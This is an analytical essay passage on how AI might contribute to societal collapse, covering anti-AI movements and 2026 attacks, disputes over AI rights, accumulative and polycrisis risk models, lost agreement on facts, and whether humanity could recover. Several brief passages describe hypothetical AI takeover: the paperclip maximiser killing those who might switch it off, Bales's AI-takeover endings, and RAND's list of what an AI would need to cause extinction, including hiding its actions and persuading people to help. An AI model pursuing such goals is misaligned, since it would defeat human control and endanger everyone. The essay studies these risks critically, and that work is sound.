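The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines blocs divided by how they make a living, whereas de Garis's camps disagree about the fate of the species. "AI-loyalists" would include AI entrepreneurs, their employees and the many firms that depend on them. They would face "anti-AI radicals", whose main experience of AI is losing their jobs or independence to it. Jedlička expects this split only if governments fail to help the people who lose out, for example by redistributing income or protecting some jobs.

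Jedlička's more original claim is that upheaval could come before the technology people fear. Many writers use "technological singularity" to mean the point at which AI becomes far more capable than humans. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in the life of a society that happens because people expect that point to arrive soon. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't count. It might even prevent the breakthrough people were expecting.

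Jedlička draws on several mechanisms from social science, including the self-fulfilling belief. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The parallel with AI is looser, but he points out that when a company lays off staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause.

To form a movement, people need an organisation, a shared account of what is wrong and a political opportunity, as well as someone or something to blame. Marx predicted a struggle between workers and capitalists. Socialist movements then used his theory as a programme, and their opponents organised against them. Such countermobilisation could make a conflict over AI grow, because each side's success would give the other a reason to recruit. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than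 displaced workers were in the past.

He also uses reactance, Jack Brehm's 1966 psychological theory that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to get it back. An employee whose boss insists on AI for every task may come to hate a tool she would happily have chosen herself. Reactance could explain why people resist AI even when it benefits them, but joining an armed group takes much more than resenting a tool.

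All three mechanisms are plausible, but Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong they are. The blocs might also overlap too much to fight. For example, a translator can lose work to AI while her pension fund profits from AI companies, and she may use a chatbot every day.

Jedlička acknowledges that nobody can predict when such an upheaval would come or how it would end. Even participants in revolutions often fail to see them coming. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, while a successful one might turn against AI companies and researchers. He is probably right, but this unpredictability makes his theory hard to test, since both calm and revolt are consistent with it. The theory is more useful as a reason to distrust forecasts of smooth change, including the accounts of gradual decline he criticises, than as a forecast.

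### Should machines have rights?

People could also fight over how to treat AI. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told the Guardian in November 2024 that he feared "social ruptures" between people who think AI systems are conscious and people who don't. Believers would see skeptics as cruelly exploiting beings that can suffer, while skeptics would think believers had been fooled by an imitation. The disagreement could divide families, for instance if a widower grew attached to a chatbot that imitated his dead wife.

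The psychologist Lucius Caviola argues in *AI Rights Will Divide Us* (2024) that this disagreement will be hard to settle because many people will become fond of humanlike AI companions, while companies and users would lose money and convenience if those companions had rights. Jedlička also expects attachment to turn some people into advocates for AI, citing an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak.

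Surveys show that people disagree about AI sentience, but there is little sign that they feel strongly about it. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient (able to feel). In the same survey, 38% would support legal rights for sentient AI if it existed, and 69% wanted to ban creating it. Answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of the 300 Americans surveyed credited ChatGPT with at least some capacity for experience.

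*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues including Caviola, covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals. Animals have had passionate defenders for decades, and the most extreme have burned laboratories but killed very few people.

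The frightening precedent for a war over AI rights is the American Civil War, which began over slavery. But the slaveholders controlled eleven state governments, with their own militias and taxes, whereas supporters and opponents of AI rights live in the same neighborhoods. Enslaved people could also escape and fight for their own freedom, while AI systems may one day argue for theirs, and the persuasion experiments suggest they would argue well. So far the dispute has stayed mostly in essays and legislatures, including those of Idaho and Utah, which have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

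### Protest and violence by late 2026

Most opponents of AI have used peaceful means, and many of them object to data centres rather than to AI itself. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose the construction of data centres, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump Calls Opposition to AI Data Centers a Mistake* (2026). Peaceful opposition has had some success, which gives opponents less reason to turn to violence. The same article cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The Republican governor of Texas has stopped approving grid connections for huge new projects until a review is complete, as reported in Globes' *אמריקה רוצה AI אבל אף אחד לא רוצה חוות שרתים בחצר האחורית*.

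A few activists have gone further. In September 2025, some went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others have tried data poisoning, planting corrupted material where AI companies will collect it as training data. Jedlička mentions both as early signs of resistance but concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

On 6 November 2026 more than 100 activists occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam and climbed its cranes. The occupation was part of a two-day campaign with protests planned in 16 countries, according to Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests*. Police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, and some demonstrators clashed with officers, NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) reports.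 Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* adds that police seized break-in tools and that the site was damaged.

The protesters had different causes. A climate and justice group called the protest, and *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes pro-Palestinian activists who came because Microsoft has sold software to the Israeli military. A coalition like this can occupy a building site, but its members might not agree on what to fight for.

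In the United States, local officials have received threats over data centres and police have arrested residents at public meetings (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). Wilkins reported in September 2026 that protesters had ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (*Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

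Violence against people has been much rarer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026) in October. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes the two attacks the study focuses on.

On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days before the shooting. Police had made no arrest by late October.

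Prosecutors allege that on 10 April a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set the gate on fire. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty.

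CSIS considers both attacks terrorism, but nobody died, and its researchers found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them. If the charges in San Francisco are true, the suspect shared the motive of the Terrans in de Garis's book, because the suspect's document also described AI as a threat to humanity. De Garis predicted that opponents would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories in the lead-up to war. The San Francisco attack is the best example so far of Jedlička's point that people can react violently to what they expect from AI. The shooting in Indianapolis fits these ideas less well, because opponents of that data centre were mostly worried about water, electricity and pollution.

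In other cases AI was one grievance among several. In June the FBI said it had foiled a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that the Justice Department said one motive was opposition to data centres. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes a looser connection, in which a suspect had been in contact with a group that complained about data centres using up water.

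In the deadliest case, two self-described "ecofascists" attacked a mosque in San Diego in May. Their manifesto also complained about low-quality AI content, according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*. They targeted Muslims rather than AI companies, so resentment of AI may be most dangerous when combined with an older hatred.

Sabotage can affect many more people than a shooting. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and cut power to about 45,000 households, some for days. A letter in the name of Vulkangruppe, a far-left group that had earlier sabotaged a Tesla factory, claimed responsibility and complained about AI's energy use, among other things.

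Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, said at an event covered by The National that technology executives make matters worse when they describe AI as both inevitable and hugely disruptive, because some listeners conclude that violence is their only remaining option. He also warned against treating organised opposition to data centres as extremism. Police don't always distinguish between the two. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a document that shows police searching social media for posts against data centres.

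Such monitoring could backfire, because peaceful movements sometimes restrain their own members, as the elders do in Fearon and Laitin's account of ethnic peace. In November 2025, the protest group Stop AI warned police and AI companies about a member who it said had renounced non-violence. Activists who expect the police to treat them as suspects may be less willing to give such warnings.

### What a war would require

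The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source for research on war, counts a dispute between a government and its opponents as an armed conflict only if an organised group fights for power or territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. The two attacks that CSIS examined involved no known group and killed nobody.

Fearon and Laitin are among the scholars who concluded that grievances explain little about civil war. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), their study of wars between 1945 and 1999, found that civil war depended more on whether a small band of rebels could survive, which was easier in countries with poor and unstable governments, large populations and mountains to hide in. They estimated that a country near the bottom of the income scale had about an 18% chance of civil war over a decade, compared with about 1% for a country near the top. The protests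 and attacks described here took place in rich countries, and Dutch police were clearing the Amsterdam site within hours.

Small armed groups can survive in rich countries without holding territory. West Germany's Red Army Faction killed more than 30 people over two decades. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society and killed three people in 17 years. He still inspires opponents of technology. A similar anti-AI group could terrorise researchers and perhaps slow their work, but without cheap autonomous weapons it would kill far fewer people than Chin's threshold of several million.

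A civil war also needs a population that divides into sides, and opinion on AI cuts across the existing ones. According to polling in Globes, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans oppose a data centre in their own community. President Trump praises data centres as a goose that lays golden eggs, while Republican candidates are finding they can win votes by opposing them. The risk would be greater if the state itself split, for instance if a governor sent police to close a data centre that the president had sent soldiers to protect. No such split had occurred by late 2026.

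War is more plausible in a poor or unstable country where AI makes an existing conflict worse. A government might build a data centre on one ethnic group's land, use up the local water and spend the profits on another group. Rebels could then use these grievances to recruit people, even those who had never thought about godlike machines.

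## How could separate harms add up to a collapse?

None of the dangers described so far seems likely to bring down a rich and stable country by itself, but propaganda, job losses and violence over AI might do so together if each left the country less able to cope with the next. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the accumulative pathway to catastrophe, as opposed to the decisive one, and describes how it could happen.

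### Decisive and accumulative pathways

Most writers on existential risk have imagined the decisive pathway, a single abrupt event. The standard example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people ask a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over the computers and factories it needs, and each gain helps it acquire more. It kills the people who might switch it off, and nothing in society is strong enough to resist it.

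Many ordinary AI systems, each doing some damage, could together cause a collapse without any superintelligence. One might harm elections and another the job market, until society can no longer absorb a shock that it once could have. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulative pathway to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other, to explain how small harms could have such large effects. She divides a catastrophe into four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, its amplification, and a threshold beyond which the whole system changes abruptly. The North American blackout of August 2003 went through all four. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, and a software bug kept the alarms from alerting the operators. The current moved to other lines and overloaded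 them, so they shut down too. Once enough lines had failed, much of the remaining grid went down within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

Kasirzadeh applies the same stages to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect each other. In politics, for example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance. But nobody can calculate how much strain a country's trust in its courts can take before it fails, as engineers can for the current in a power line, and she leaves where the thresholds lie to later research. Systems analysis is therefore a useful guide to what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that societies fail as abruptly as power grids.

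### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants are involved in almost everything people do. Propagandists use these assistants to tailor messages to each person and adjust them as opinions change. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices such as fridges, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.

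Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a universal basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

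Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people without electricity. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of each other to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

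Kasirzadeh supports some of the early steps with research. She cites studies of self-censorship under surveillance, reports of phone hacking against opposition politicians in Greece, and an experiment in which drug-design software turned out to be good at designing poisons. She also gives reasons to think that automated trading programs could trigger each other in a crash.

She only narrates the later steps. Her figures for job losses and wealth are invented, and she doesn't explain why a basic income would fail everywhere. She covers the step from riots to war in two sentences, mentioning desperation and opportunism but no past war that began this way.

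The historical evidence that blackouts lead to riots is mixed. When New York lost power in July 1977, during a fiscal crisis, people looted more than 1,600 shops and set hundreds of fires. The city stayed largely calm in the 2003 blackout. This fits Kasirzadeh's main idea, since the same kind of shock did more harm when the city was already in trouble, but the 1977 blackout also began after dark, when looting is easier. However, the Ukrainian state has survived long blackouts caused by Russian attacks on its power grid since 2022. Ukraine's neighbours have helped by sending electricity and equipment, which few countries could spare if grids failed on three continents.

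The cyberattack is also an odd choice of final shock. An accumulative catastrophe should end with what Kasirzadeh calls "a modest perturbation", one that a healthy society would survive. Cutting off power to billions of people would be a disaster even in a world with honest media and full employment, and it would far exceed anything hackers have done. The first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack, in December 2015, cut off about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. A second pandemic like Covid-19 would have tested her idea better, because we know most governments got through the first one.

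### Harms that weaken the response

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument more cautiously. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales, an Oxford philosopher, starts by assuming that nobody dominates the world, that AI changes it slowly enough for people to keep up, and that no AI system is as insatiable as the paperclip maker. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover stories, at least as the start of a catastrophe.

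He then claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other much worse, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. The first claim is easy to accept because cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and accidents already happen, and AI could make all of them more common.

The second claim matters most for societal collapse. Bales argues that some harms would damage a society's general ability to respond to trouble, which would make every other harm worse. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Inequality could produce ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might not notice how bad things had become, or have much reason to act. Disinformation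 could keep everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong.

Harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, and the unemployed become alienated and more open to disinformation. The total harm depends on how much each round causes in the next. If each unit of harm causes half a unit more, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two units. If each causes 0.9 of a unit, the total is ten. If each causes one unit or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. So a loop can make things much worse without ending in collapse, and Bales doesn't estimate how strong the real loops are.

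Under his third claim, Bales discusses three endings in detail. In the first, a few people, companies or states hold nearly all power for a very long time. In the second, humanity gradually loses control to AI. In the third, a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover. None of these is a lawless world, and social breakdown is mostly a stage on the way to them. He mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might also succumb to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

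Bales claims only that all of this is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that any of it is likely. He compares his method to the way NASA engineers consider how a space mission could go wrong without having to show that it will. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but his argument gives little idea of how worried we should be, because he deliberately sets aside the benefits of AI and cases where one harm reduces another, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. NASA's engineers also have to consider the backup systems before they can say how dangerous a fault is.

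### Losing agreement on the facts

The loss of shared facts is the most debated harm in these accounts. It could contribute to almost any collapse, because people who disagree about what is happening will struggle to agree on a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI could cause this loss. People who treat a chatbot as a friend may believe what it tells them, so whoever controls the chatbot could spread disinformation through it. People who no longer know whom to trust might retreat into like-minded groups and treat outside information as a possible lie. An authoritarian government could offer a fact-checking system that was right about most things but wrong about the government's own abuses.

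The fact-checking system would do a different kind of damage, because its users would still agree with each other, but on something false. For a persecuted minority, this could be more dangerous than general confusion. The Rwandan radio station RTLM gave its listeners a common story that helped to recruit killers.

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the ways people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They argue that a democracy needs it in order to act together in a crisis such as a pandemic. Their evidence comes from workshops on invented crises, which are good for finding weaknesses but can't measure them.

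In 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found lower Covid-19 infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in each other. This is what we would expect if Seger and colleagues are right, but it is only a rough test, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways and trust isn't the same as agreement on the facts.

Experiments have tested one part of the problem, the "liar's dividend" that people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions a case from Gabon, where the president's opponents claimed that a video of him in good health was a deepfake. The claim helped set off a failed military coup.

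In a series of experiments, Schiff and colleagues showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version suggested that nobody could be sure what to believe, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Both versions increased support for the politician, regardless of the participant's party. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a simple denial. In a further experiment, fact-checking cancelled the benefit. The statements mostly failed when participants had seen a video of the scandal rather than a written report.

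These results are less alarming than the name suggests. The false claims did not consistently make participants doubt the scandal or reduce their trust in the media. Some participants may have wanted an excuse to keep supporting a politician rather than the truth about the scandal. That would be bad for accountability, but it would not mean that people had stopped agreeing on the facts.

The finding about video may be out of date, however. Schiff and colleagues first submitted their paper in April 2022, before anyone could make convincing AI video cheaply, and people may trust video less now. A survey experiment also can't show what happens after years of such claims.

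Other researchers think fears about misinformation are exaggerated. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that false stories were never scarce. They think the spread of these stories is limited by how many people want to read them, and that AI doesn't change this demand. Schiff and colleagues cite similar work that found fake news is only a small part of what most people read. Even Bales concedes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far.

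This argument is strong for fake news websites, which most people never visit. It is weaker for chatbots, because people choose to consult them and the persuasion experiments suggest that chatbots can change minds. But chatbots could also give people more facts in common, if millions of people with different politics ask the same few systems about a rumour and get accurate answers.

Americans already disagree about whether Joe Biden legitimately won the 2020 election, and AI had little to do with it. In an August 2023 CNN poll, 69% of Republicans doubted that his win was legitimate, although there is no evidence of fraud that could have changed the result. The false claim that the election was stolen led to a violent attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but Biden took office two weeks later and the courts kept working. A society can evidently survive deep disagreement about a basic fact,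 at least while judges and election officials still do their jobs.

### What if society repairs the damage?

An invented example illustrates an accumulative catastrophe and how much depends on a society's ability to repair itself. Suppose that a society starts with a resilience of 100 and collapses if a shock takes it to zero. Each year it loses 5 points, even after any repairs. At the start, a shock of 60 would leave it with 40 points. After ten years it has only 50 points left, so the same shock destroys it.

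Now suppose that AI does 8 points of damage each year, but the society repairs a quarter of the existing gap between its resilience and 100. The repairs grow with the gap. If the gap reached 32, a quarter of it would be 8, which would cancel the year's damage. Resilience therefore never falls below 68, and the society can survive the shock in any year. The last column of the table shows what happens if it repairs only 15% of the gap.

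| Year | Net loss of 5 a year | 8 of damage, repairs of 25% of the gap | 8 of damage, repairs of 15% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 75 | 76 | 70 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 57 |
| 20 | 0 | 68 | 49 |

Repairs that grow with the damage are negative feedback, a response that counteracts a change. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh relies entirely on positive feedback, in which harms reinforce each other. He says the same about work on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people. He thinks people who see a technology harming them will organise against it and demand new rules. The campaigns that have blocked or delayed data centres in the United States are a modest example.

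Jedlička also expects the response to differ between countries. The European Union has strong workers' rights and social security, which may help it absorb job losses. China's government has enough control over the economy to restrict how companies use AI. If he is right, a worldwide collapse is less likely, because some countries would still be stable and could send help to those in trouble, as Ukraine's neighbours have done.

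His criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh says in a note to one of her diagrams that society may recover for a time between setbacks. In another note she asks how researchers could recognise the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. But these ideas play almost no part in her 2040 scenario, where every attempt at repair fails. The expected new jobs never appear in large numbers, the basic income falls short, and no country seems to do better than the rest. She doesn't explain why everyone would fail at once.

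Resistance doesn't always lead to repair, though. A riot may persuade a parliament to pass a law, or it may just wreck a city and frighten the government into more surveillance. Jedlička acknowledges that although societies have often corrected themselves in time, this is a poor guarantee that they will do so again, and we may think it normal only because we are descended from the survivors. He adds that AI systems smarter than people could disrupt society in ways that no earlier technology has.

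Bales's argument suggests that exhausted institutions and disinformation could weaken the repairs. If repairs fell from 25% to 15% of the gap, the society in the example would have only 57 points left after ten years, and the shock of 60 would destroy it, even though the yearly damage had not changed. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička therefore disagree largely about whether AI would weaken a society's ability to repair itself faster than people could strengthen it, and neither offers a measurement.

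Kasirzadeh does respond to a different objection, that her model is too complex to use because nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the simpler paperclip story ignores how AI affects a real society, while her model could help people decide what to monitor. She proposes that separate bodies watch different parts of society and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to test the model with computer simulations.

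This is a reasonable defence of further research, but it doesn't answer Jedlička. He objects that the model leaves out how people respond, not that it is too complex. If realism is the reason to accept a complex model, that omission is a serious flaw. The simulations could answer him by including those responses, but researchers would first need to know how strong to make them.

Monitoring may also be harder than Kasirzadeh suggests. Financial regulators had plenty of data before the 2008 crisis, but most failed to foresee it. In the invented example, the first two societies have 75 and 76 points after five years, although only one is heading for collapse. To tell them apart, a monitor would have to measure how quickly each recovers from setbacks.

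Ecologists have had some success detecting when a system is approaching a tipping point. In a 2009 paper that Kasirzadeh cites, Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they get closer to one. Scheffer and others later found signs of this slowing among the early Pueblo societies of the American Southwest before several periods of upheaval. That study used centuries of tree-ring data on when people cut wood for building, but a government worried about AI would need a measure that gives a warning within a few years.

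## Could humanity recover from such a collapse?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also destroy humanity's future. A collapse that began with ethnic war or mass unrest would be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out or never recovered.

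Not everyone would call the second outcome existential. In a risk assessment that the RAND Corporation prepared for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "existential risk" only for extinction, so even a permanent collapse wouldn't count as long as some people survived.

### Severe or permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure involving AI could spread and what would have to go wrong for the harm to become permanent. They warn against treating evidence of severe harm as evidence of permanent harm. A collapse is irreversible only if survivors permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation, which need not look like ours. Anyone who claims a collapse would be irreversible has to explain why rebuilding would stay impossible, not just why it would take a long time. The city of Rome had perhaps a million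 inhabitants under the emperors. An observer in the year 1000 might have thought it would never be that large again, but it reached that number in the 1930s.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the point as a formula:

existential risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* is the probability that, if it happens, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its own future. The last term, *r*, covers permanent outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the catastrophe adds half a percentage point to existential risk, but if *Q* is 50%, it adds five points. So two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree tenfold about the existential risk from it.

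The formula is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of its terms. They also point out that *Q* can be misleading. If ten in every hundred possible futures contain a catastrophe, and one of those ten catastrophes is permanent, *Q* is 90%. A policy that prevented five of the recoverable catastrophes would lower *Q* to 80% without making anyone less safe.

### How large were past catastrophes?

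Even the worst ethnic killings and wars of the last century fell far short of threatening humanity's survival. The table compares two of them with suggested thresholds for a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković thought 10 million deaths would clearly be enough, though they drew no exact line. In 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population.

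| Event or threshold | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000 | about 0.01% of 5.7 billion |
| Second World War | about 70 million | about 3% of 2.3 billion |
| Chin's "several million", taken as three million | 3 million | 0.04% of today's 8.3 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | 0.12% of today's 8.3 billion |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 830 million | 10% of today's 8.3 billion |

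The Second World War passes the two lower thresholds but not the highest. A war that killed the same share of people today would kill about 250 million, and the world's population would probably regain its earlier size within a few years. The Black Death was proportionally much worse, but Europe's kingdoms survived it. It killed between a quarter and over half of Europe's population, and possibly as much as 20% of the world's, according to a review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk (Undark, 2020).

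However, the share of the world's population killed is a poor measure of what a genocide does to its victims, because a people can suffer a permanent loss even when the total number of human beings barely changes. Human Rights Watch estimated that the killers in Rwanda murdered about three quarters of the country's Tutsi.

### Could the survivors feed themselves?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation could kill off humanity within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport and government fail at once for more than six months. In her mildest case, half of humanity has died, perhaps in a pandemic, but roads, buildings and the climate are unharmed.

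Rodriguez doubts that everything would fail everywhere in this case, because four billion people could probably keep some regions functioning. If everything did fail, survivors would live on what was left in shops and warehouses, and many would fight over it. She expects these supplies to keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm.

Survivors could find it hard to learn to farm. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where the Inuit knew how to hunt and lived well. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she thinks at least a tenth of them could keep farming without modern supplies.

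Rodriguez is optimistic that humanity would survive, but expects only several tens of millions of people to remain in the long run, so about 99% of the four billion who lived through the original disaster would die. A collapse that began with unrest or ethnic war would start from a better position, with most people alive and the fields intact. But fighting can cause hunger even where the land is good, as the famine in Sudan has shown since 2024.

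Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if a nuclear winter and biological weapons killed 99.99% of people and left 800,000. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. One reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, and every group would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 multiplied by itself 800 times, or about one in 3,000.

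That calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez says it understates the danger if they aren't. A 1% chance of a single shock that killed every group, such as a new disease, would be about 30 times the risk she calculates. She thinks it is very hard for a disaster to affect the whole world equally, which is a good reason to expect some groups to escape.

She calls her post a first attempt. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive the first years without modern food, water and power. She leaves out the risks of a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, or a dystopia that people never escape.

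### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In 2025 three RAND researchers asked whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by considering how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

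Nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. The world's more than 12,000 warheads are too few to irradiate all its farmland, and the fires they started would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. A combination of engineered diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable land, if only near the poles. However, a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and factories can already produce such gases.

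Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had begun to collapse, because it would still have to find and kill the survivors.

This makes extinction an unlikely result of the social catastrophes in particular. A militia that wants to destroy one ethnic group has no reason to hunt down everyone else, and rioters who bring down a government also shut the factories that a plan for extinction would need. But the RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether survivors would rebuild. Vermeer says only that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and Rodriguez thinks so few survivors would be more likely to die out.

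### Rebuilding

Ord argues that people could probably rebuild civilisation because isolated peoples have built civilisations at least seven times. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, and books about how things work. The philosopher William MacAskill is similarly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is Hiroshima, where some trams were running again within three days of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima could get workers and supplies from the rest of Japan, so it is better evidence of recovery from a local disaster than from a global one.

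In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle made the best-known argument that humanity could not rebuild. He thought the inhabitants of a planet get only one chance at an advanced civilisation, because the first attempt uses up the coal, oil and rich ores. Ord has a good answer about metals. People have moved them rather than destroyed them, and melting down old railings is easier than smelting iron from ore.

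Coal and oil are a bigger problem because nobody can reuse them. MacAskill thinks enough easily mined coal remains for a second industrial revolution, but worries that we may burn it. Charcoal and hydroelectric power could partly replace fossil fuels. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal from planted forests, and dams could supply power if people could maintain them. Depletion would probably slow recovery and keep the population smaller for a long time, but Hoyle's conclusion that it makes recovery impossible is much harder to defend.

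### Were past collapses so bad?

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* that collapse has often turned out better for ordinary people than for the richest 1%. When a large, hierarchical state, which he calls a "Goliath", fell, its subjects lost its protection but might also escape its taxes, forced labour and wars. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people in much of western Europe grew taller after Roman rule ended.

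This evidence is biased towards people who lived long enough to benefit from the collapse. A survivor may eat better because there are fewer people to feed. Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), notes that the book covers more than 300 states, but that Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people of those millennia are missing from the historical record.

But Kemp expects a modern collapse to be longer and more dire than any before, and he gave the Guardian some of his reasons in 2025. Rulers fighting to regain control now have nuclear weapons, where they once had swords or muskets. When a state fell, people could once return to farming or foraging, but most of us now depend on global infrastructure for food. By one common estimate, about half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which is made in large factories.

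### Does global connection help or hurt?

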